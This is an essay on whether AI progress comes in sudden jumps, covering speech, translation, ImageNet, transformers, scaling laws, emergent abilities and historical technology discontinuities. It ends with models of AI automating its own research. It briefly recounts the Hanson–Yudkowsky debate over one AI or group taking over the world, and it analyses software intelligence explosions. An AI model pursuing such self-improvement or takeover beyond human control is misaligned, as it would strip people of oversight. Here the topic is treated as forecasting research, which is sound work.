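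Saon and colleagues at IBM expected machines to match human accuracy in transcribing conversation "within the next decade". Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that its system had done so. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. The announcement came early partly because the target had changed. IBM had assumed that people get about 4% of words wrong, a number that Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". IBM's researchers replied in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that nobody had reached parity yet, and that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) put the best published error rate at 4.3%,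 still above the 4% or so that IBM had originally assumed for people.

### Machine translation

In 1987 Jelinek's group applied almost the same formula to translation, with an English sentence in place of the words and a French one in place of the sound. The program treats the French sentence as if the speaker had thought of it in English, and tries to recover the English original. It learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. When the group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer rejected them, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science".

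Opinion among researchers then changed within a few years. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2007) cites an analysis of 16,500 papers that dates the start of the shift to 1988. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson remembers colleagues treating work on real text as an eccentricity until 1990, when "the atmosphere seemed to flip, quite abruptly". Church thinks the AI winter helped, because after the funding cuts researchers wanted methods that gave reliable results. Eugene Charniak, who changed his own mind, later called the earlier belief in logic a "false track" (*Charniak gets lifetime award*, Brown University, 2011).

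Products took much longer. In 2004 Franz Och's research system needed a few days to translate one sentence, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). Google hired Och that year and had the computers to speed up the translation. Google launched its statistical system in April 2006, eighteen years after the rejected paper. Och noted in *Statistical machine translation live* (2006) that most of the best commercial systems still used rules at the time.

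The second change in translation, from counting phrases to neural networks, came in 2016. A neural translator uses one network to turn the source sentence into lists of numbers and another to write the translation piece by piece. For each piece, a mechanism called attention sets how much weight to give each part of the source sentence. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, explain that such systems had been worse in practice than phrase-based ones because they were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. Google used deeper networks, split rare words into common pieces and ran the system on special chips.

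Google announced that the new system made 60% fewer errors. Human raters had scored translations of 500 single sentences per language pair, taken from Wikipedia and news sites, on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Chinese, the old system averaged 4.04, the new one 4.59 and human translators 4.99, so the new system closed nearly 60% of the gap between the old system and people.

Users got that whole improvement in one update, but researchers had expected much of it. On a public English-to-French test scored by overlap with human translations, an older phrase-based system scored 37.0 points, an earlier neural system 39.2, and Google's single model 38.95. Google had roughly matched the best published neural work on this test, and its main achievement was making the method fast and reliable enough for a product. In *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Le and Schuster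 (2016) called the result their largest improvement to date, ten years after the phrase-based launch.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

The best candidate for a sudden jump comes from image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then labelled new photographs. Each program got five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

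The programs that won in 2010 and 2011 were already partly statistical. People designed the "features", such as summaries of the edges in each patch of an image, and the program learned from data how to combine them. The 2012 winner, a neural network called AlexNet from the University of Toronto, learned the features as well. It took in raw pixels and passed them through a series of layers, each computing weighted sums of the outputs of the layer below. During training, the software compared the network's answer with the right label and adjusted all 60 million weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the early layers of such a network have learned to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger patterns.

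*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives the winning results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2015 result.

| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
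| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 47% |

At the rate of the year before, the improvement in 2012 was worth

$$\frac{25.8 - 16.4}{28.2 - 25.8} = \frac{9.4}{2.4} \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

Subtracting the one year that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of 2.9 years. Percentage points are a poor unit because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The discontinuity is 4.1 years on a logarithmic scale and 5.7 years using the reciprocal of the error rate. These figures agree with the 3, 4 and 6 years in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. All three are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

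But all of these numbers depend on an "earlier rate" that comes from just two contests. Two points always fit a straight line, so they can't show how much results normally vary from year to year. A different set of entrants could have changed the answer completely. The Xerox team came second in 2010 with 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%. If the 2010 winner had not entered, the earlier rate would have been 7.8 points a year, and AlexNet's gain would have been equal to 1.2 years of progress, hardly a jump. On the other hand, the runner-up in 2012 had 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the best entries without deep learning improved by only 2 points in two years. At that rate, AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was equal to about ten years of progress. The organisers also changed some of the categories between years.

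After 2012, the ImageNet error kept falling by 29% to 47% a year, so 2012 looks more like the start of fast, continuous progress than a one-off discontinuity. By 2015 the winning network had beaten the usual human figure of about 5%, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* traces to the better of the human annotators.

The choice of method did change abruptly. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep-learning entries in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011 and one, AlexNet, in 2012, while nearly all the 2014 entries used deep learning. It quotes three pioneers of deep learning, who recalled that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" networks of AlexNet's type until 2012. A similar network, LeNet, had existed since 1998, although *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, describes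 accuracy as starting to rise "after years of nothing". Researchers had lacked a huge set of labelled photographs, which ImageNet provided from 2009, and cheap graphics chips powerful enough to train on it.

### Language models

A language model that looks at only two previous words misses connections between words that are further apart, a weakness the linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed out in the 1950s. In "The man who said that it would rain is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", and any number of words can come between them. Church expected the next generation of researchers to take this objection more seriously, because the easy gains from word counts would run out, and he wondered whether the 2010s would bring a return to rules. *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) describes how the next rebellion instead brought back neural networks, which learn many long-distance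 patterns from data.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design first tried on translation. Earlier networks for language mostly read a sentence in order and kept a running summary. A transformer instead relies on attention, a technique that Google's 2016 translation system already used. For each word, it computes a score for every other word available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix in information from the other words. A word can therefore draw directly on a distant one. During training, the computer can also process all the words of a passage at once, which makes it practical to train very large models.

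Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average penalty

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually comes next. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. This is still the job of Jelinek's language model, but with thousands of earlier words to go on instead of two. Grammar, facts and some kinds of reasoning all help with the guess, so a model that predicts well has to pick up a good deal of each. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2 model of the year before. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its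 input, without any further training.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so a user who types in a question might get back a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train the model further on good answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained this way. More recently, developers have also used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check whether an answer is right.

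### Why it looked sudden from outside

Methods took a long time to go from a first working version to wide use, but the delay got shorter. The dates are approximate, and some depend on what counts as the same method.

| Method | Early version | Clear success on tests | Wide public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | early 1970s | 1980s | late 1990s (dictation software) |
| Statistical translation | 1987 | by 2005 | 2006 (Google Translate) |
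| Neural networks for images | by 1998 | 2012 | from about 2013 (photo search) |
| Transformer language models | 2017 | 2018–2020 | 2022 (ChatGPT) |

A person who followed only the last column would have seen one surprise after another. Most of the practical benefit also tends to come late in a long decline in error rates. A transcript with 43% of the words wrong is nearly worthless, while one with 6% wrong is about as good as a professional's transcript after a second listener has corrected it. Similarly, when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, public attention jumped by far more than capability did. Programmers had already been able to use GPT-3 for more than two years, and ChatGPT added further training and a free web page where anyone could type.

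Experts did not all see these breakthroughs coming. Most vision researchers had dismissed neural networks before 2012, and the pace of progress in speech recognition surprised IBM's own speech team. The years of work behind a method are easy to see once it has succeeded, but plenty of methods with just as many years behind them went nowhere. The delay between a method's first results and its widespread use may also be shrinking. Two decades passed between IBM's first statistical translations and a product that millions of people could use, while the transformer took about five years. If this trend is real, the public will get less warning next time. However, it rests on only four cases, and the transformer built on decades of neural-network research.

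### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws on this history to argue that general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In his account, putting researchers' knowledge into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off while computing gets steadily cheaper. Eventually somebody wins with search or learning on a much larger scale. Besides speech and vision, Sutton's examples include chess, where Deep Blue won by massive search, and Go, where search and learning from self-play succeeded about twenty years later.

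Critics reply that statistical systems still rely on human knowledge, which now enters through the network's design and its training data. Sutton concedes that modern vision networks still have "convolution" built in, which applies the same small filters all over an image. This design reflects people's knowledge that a cat looks the same in any part of a picture. The data contain even more human knowledge. People labelled the ImageNet photographs, translated the speeches of the Canadian parliament, and wrote the text that language models learn from. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, raises a related doubt about how wide a range of problems general methods can solve.

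I.B.M.'s experience supports Sutton on the narrower point about rules. The grammar the team felt sure about added little, and Jelinek reports that once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text, the gains from some cleverer language models were too small to justify the added complexity. The critics are right that computing power alone was not enough, because people still had to find designs, such as the transformer, that could use it.

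This disagreement affects how sudden we should expect progress to be. Computing power grows fairly smoothly, so if it mainly drives progress, capability should usually grow smoothly too. Scaling laws suggest that the error of language models does fall smoothly as computing power increases. If progress depends more on finding the right design, it could come in bursts. ImageNet shows how both can be true at once, since an old idea was hardly used until the chips and data were good enough, and then became dominant in a field within two years.

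Symbolic methods are still used. Much of the software around a language model consists of rules that people wrote, and the model can run that software when a task requires an exact answer. When AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, they wrote key proofs in Lean, a language that lets a symbolic program check every step against fixed rules of logic. The language model could try thousands of unlikely ideas because the checker would reject any proof with a false step.

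## How often progress comes in jumps

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one small group, or a single machine, would take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. If it rests on a few deep insights, whoever finds the last one could leap far ahead of everyone else. Jumps should be rare if it is instead a large collection of small tools, because no single discovery can matter that much.

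Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He counted no more than three times in history when a set of tools improved one another enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

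Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when a few big steps account for much of it. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued that progress usually isn't lumpy. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern looks the same in every academic field. Studies of innovation find mostly small improvements, with a larger one now and then. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up little of the total gain. Big ideas also need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect. Hanson granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

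The citation evidence is weak because a paper that builds entirely on the transformer counts as one citation, the same as a paper that mentions it in passing.

People get less warning when progress comes in a few large jumps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it takes a single discovery, which is equally likely to come in any year, there is about a 2.5% chance that it arrives within five years. If it takes 100 equal discoveries, one after another, at an average of two years each, they will probably take between 180 and 220 years, and the chance of finishing in five is practically zero. (For $n$ such steps, the typical spread is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the average.) This is why Hanson thought an early surprise was so unlikely.

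Yudkowsky replied that human brains had already done what Engelbart's team could not. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general plan, yet humans took over the planet. He attributed this to compounding advantages and to how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Hanson reads the research as showing that several modest changes to the brain gave people language and culture, with no clear difference in architecture.

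The two accounts are compatible. Human evolution supports Hanson's view of how designs improve and Yudkowsky's view of how much can follow from a modest improvement. It is also only one case, and nobody would be here to discuss it if it had gone differently. Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

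### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for such examples in technology generally. Its researchers gathered suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and chose one or more things to measure about each, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They counted 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but in most cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead.

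| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
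| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | temperature of superconductors | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the largest robust jump. The Eiffel Tower represents a larger one, about 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace did not count it as robust. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice its power, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, another eleven doublings that would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of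 nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

Nuclear weapons made no clear difference to the cost of an explosion. In 2014 dollars, an additional nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400, not counting the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. The wider data fit this idea, since the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7.

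Thresholds explain several of the jumps. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When they could, they were already about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Grace thinks that people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump in 1957. AI could produce such jumps too. An AI that does 95% of a job may replace nobody, so a small further improvement might have a large effect on employment.

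Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps averaged one per trend per thousand years and accounted for about 14% of all the progress. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it chose trends that seemed likely to have jumps. Some trends also overlap, and four of the ten events come from three measures of how fast things crossed the Atlantic. There are also errors in the other direction. The researchers covered some trends for only short periods, and most of the jumps they found came after 1800, so an average that includes thousands of years of ancient history may be too low for modern technology.

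Two of the trends were about AI: the ImageNet error rate and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. Neither jumped even ten years ahead of its trend. The chess rating rose so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can do better than drawing a line through past records. A scaling law predicts a model's loss (the average penalty for poor guesses about the next word) from what went into training it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this version:

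$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the amount of training text. $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to experiments. If developers divide their computing power $C$ well between a larger model and more text, the law becomes simpler:

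$$L = E + kC^{-\gamma}$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured $\gamma$ at 0.093 for small transformers and used a floor of 1.9. A model with a loss of 3.9 is 2.0 above that floor. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the 2.0 by $10^{-0.093}$, or 0.81, so the loss falls to about 3.5. The next tenfold increase brings it to 3.2, and the one after that to 2.95. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by less, but the loss never drops suddenly.

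The constants vary between studies. With an exponent of 0.154, from earlier work with different data, ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the loss above the floor instead of 19%. In either case, the loss falls smoothly as long as the method stays the same and computing power grows smoothly.

### A few large changes or many small ones

A better method could cause a jump in progress. Researchers measure a new method by how much less computing power it needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs half as much counts as a twofold improvement.

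Ho and colleagues applied an extended scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, though anything from 5 to 14 months fitted the data. That amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. Developers also used about a million times as much computing power over those years, so growth in computing contributed more than better algorithms did. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

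But their formula assumed that algorithms improve at a steady rate and that a new method helps small and large models equally. They did test for a one-time change of pace and found no strong evidence of one. A study built this way could still miss it if a few changes produced most of the improvement and helped larger models more.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly when there is a lot of computing power. It puts the transformer in the second group. Based on the translation results in the original transformer paper, it estimates that the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in computing power. In the study's own small experiments, the innovations that help at any scale were together worth up to a 3.5-fold increase. Those in the second group made the smallest models worse and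 made little difference in somewhat larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most changes had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

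They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading language networks before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The gap between the two widened as computing power grew. They extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, which developers adopted after 2022, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the switch and the better balance together account for 88%.

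This is the closest thing in AI to the evidence Hanson asked for. Whether it counts as a jump depends on what we compare it with. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so we can convert each estimate into the years of budget growth that would have given the same benefit.

| Estimate of the transformer's gain | Factor | Years of growth in training budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | 1.4 |
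| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 budgets | about 77 | 3.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 352 | 4.2 |

Even the highest estimate falls well short of a moderate discontinuity, and part of that gain arrived gradually as budgets grew. But the gain was large compared with other algorithmic changes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates from the results of Gundlach and colleagues that the gains which don't depend on scale came to about 9% a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain would take about 50 years. So the transformer was probably a large jump in algorithms but only a small one in what AI could do, because computing power was also growing very fast.

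The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues used transformers with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated the LSTM results to about 100,000 times the computing power they had tested. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic, though it also gives the result quite a bit of weight. It points out that models kept improving during a year when training budgets hardly grew. Larger budgets can't explain that improvement, though better data probably can.

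Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested that idea by training small models with every combination of seven methods and seven collections of text published between 2019 and 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better methods only a 3.7-fold gain. They started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the result fits the view that changes to the network since 2017 have saved little computing power. Patel and Han warn that the result may undervalue the later changes, many of which made very large training runs possible. They also expect careful data selection to matter less in big models.

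*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looks at finished models instead of experiments. It attributes progress among the most capable models mainly to computing power, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the methods that all developers share improved by a factor of 7.5. Private techniques also matter, since some developers needed 61 times as much computing power as others to reach the same capability. At the usual growth in budgets, that gap would be a lead of about three years, but it separates the most and least efficient developers, not the leader and its closest rival.

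Innovations that depend on scale make surprises somewhat more likely, because a method that looks useless in a small experiment might be very valuable in a large one, and few organisations can afford to check. But trying the method at that scale requires a very large computer, so a small team with a clever idea is unlikely to produce the surprise.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

A smooth fall in the loss doesn't guarantee that each skill improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A company could train a larger model, get the loss it expected, and find that the model had also acquired a dangerous skill.

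In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric creates the jump. If a task requires ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Model | Accuracy on one step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% |
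| 6 | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on a single step rises by about ten percentage points from one model to the next, and a forecaster who measured it could have predicted the last column. Anyone who tested only the whole task would think the first three models had learned almost nothing and the sixth was a breakthrough.

The metric critique is right about prediction, but the jump still matters. A customer who needs all ten steps gets little from the fourth model and a useful product from the sixth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. Both measures are useful for judging suddenness, because the fine one gives warning and the coarse one is often closer to the practical effect.

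Newer studies have found jumps that remain under finer metrics. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same kinds of model repeatedly with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that learned the skill and one that did not, with few in between. This split remained when they used continuous measures of error. The share of successful runs rises gradually as models get larger, but a developer who trains only one model of each size may see several failures and then a sudden success.

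*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces some of these jumps to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for a task. In ten training runs at each of five model sizes, skills appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The largest model had 410 million weights, against 175 billion in GPT-3, so the same may not hold for today's systems.

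A model can gain individual skills abruptly while its loss falls smoothly if it learns many narrow skills at different times, because their average then changes gradually. A jump in general ability would require many skills to depend on the same missing piece. Yudkowsky's view allows for such a piece, but these experiments only show that narrow skills can arrive suddenly.

### From the record to a base rate

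AI Impacts' average implies about a 0.1% chance per year, or 1% per decade, of a jump equal to a century or more of progress. The true figure could be several times higher for modern technology, or lower for a trend that wasn't chosen because it had jumps. Anyone who puts the chance of such a jump in AI at much more than a few percent per decade therefore needs a reason specific to AI.

This base rate covers only very large jumps, but AI is advancing so fast that a much smaller one would matter. AlexNet and the transformer were each worth only a few years of progress. But at the recent pace, training compute grows more than 1,000-fold in five years, so a five-year jump today could change a great deal before anybody had time to react.

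Sharp changes in growth rate are also more common than the large jumps. In Grace's count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. This record supports fast continuous progress more than a single leap, and it suggests that any jump in AI would probably be followed by more fast progress.

All these rates come from the work of human researchers, whose numbers and thinking speed change slowly. If AI takes over the research, each improvement could add to the effort that goes into the next one. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this is the point of Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear pile, which does almost nothing as workers add fuel until it suddenly becomes extremely reactive. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power is a separate matter. We can't tell from trends in human research whether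 AI research has a similar threshold, although Engelbart's failure is weak evidence that tools which improve tools don't always take off.

If the big algorithmic gains come only with larger training runs, automated researchers would still have to wait for more computers, and progress would stay tied to the smooth growth of computing power. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Patel and Han that if the gains come mostly from better data, automated researchers could find many of them just by running tests. Anson Ho, writing in a personal capacity in Epoch AI's newsletter, leans towards the first view. After reviewing the evidence, Ho considers an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely than before, but still possible.

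## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. If AI did the research, better software would supply some of that extra effort by letting the same computers do more AI work. Progress would speed up if AI's research capacity grew faster than the remaining problems got harder; otherwise it would peter out.

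### The simplest model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study this race in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of computers never changes. Let $R$ be the total research effort so far, and $S$ the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work the computers can do. Both start at 1, and the model links them by

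$$S = R^{r}$$

The exponent $r$, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. To double $S$, the AI workforce has to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Dividing the effort by the workforce, each doubling takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

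times as long as the one before. (The workforce really grows during each doubling and not just at the end, but the ratio comes out the same.) Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
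| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Total gain after three years | about 64-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |

Research gets harder in all three columns. If $r$ is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so progress accelerates. At exactly 1, progress is exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

With $r = 2$, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Software is about 64 times as efficient after three years and about 1,000 times as efficient less than four months later. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, because software on fixed hardware must have some limit, and $r$ would fall towards zero as software approached it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this limit is only slightly above human level, since humans are just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. If $r$ is above 1 now and falls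 over time, an explosion is more likely the sooner AI takes over the research.

Progress can also be fast for a while when $r$ is below 1, because $r$ only determines how the pace changes from its starting point. Forethought expects the starting pace to be high. A developer with enough computing power to train a leading model can then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies on the same computers, and many millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson guess that this would cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. If it starts at one month and $r$ is 0.7, the first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would therefore improve 32-fold in 300 days, starting from systems that could already do all of AI research, before progress became slow.

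The first such systems might start more slowly. If they needed thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate $r$ for human research before AI takes it over. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a typical improvement of 28% a year on large problems. Employment of programmers and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so $r$ is about 4. Eth and Davidson put little weight on this figure and rely more on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort in computer vision by the number of researchers in the field.

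| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that $r$ for language models is at least as high as for vision. Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these estimates leave out. Counting other gains, such as faster-running models, alongside better training methods might double $r$. Counting new abilities, and not only more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. That gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware grew throughout the historical record but stays fixed in the model. They conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely", but the final range includes values below and above 1, and each adjustment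 is large enough to change whether $r$ exceeds 1.

A weakness of the method is that it counts only people, although AI researchers also had far more computers to experiment on each year. Cunningham and colleagues propose counting both, weighted by how much developers spend on each. They collect the necessary figures but warn that many are poor. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year, and salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model. On those numbers, research effort roughly tripled every year, so an $r$ of 1 requires software efficiency to triple every year too.

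Estimates of how fast efficiency grows range widely. Ho and colleagues' estimate of about threefold a year, which covers only the first stage of training, puts $r$ at about 1. A newer estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole process, puts it at about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues found 1.5-fold a year for gains that work at small scale, which would put it at about 0.4. These rough calculations assume that effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates. But they show that much of the dispute about $r$ is over how to measure algorithmic progress, and whether gains that depended on ever larger training runs would continue without them.

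### Three bottlenecks

The simplest model assumes that research needs only AI labour. But ideas about AI usually have to be tested, and tests use the same scarce computers as everything else. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and nearly all of the rest went into experiments and other work that never became part of a product. In the worst case, every idea needs a test and the computers are already fully used, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would only lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

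Eth and Davidson reply that better software also lets the same computers run more experiments. If training a model of a given quality takes half the computing power, they can run twice as many. Researchers can also learn from small tests, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with time to spare could find bugs before a test starts, stop tests once the result is clear, and concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as writing better instructions and tools for existing models.

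This reply is weaker for methods that only show their value in the largest models, because those methods still need large tests. Eth and Davidson also concede that, as computers grew, researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale, and that fixed hardware would offer no new scales. Two economists have tried to estimate how far labour can replace experiments from changes in their relative price, but the results were inconclusive.

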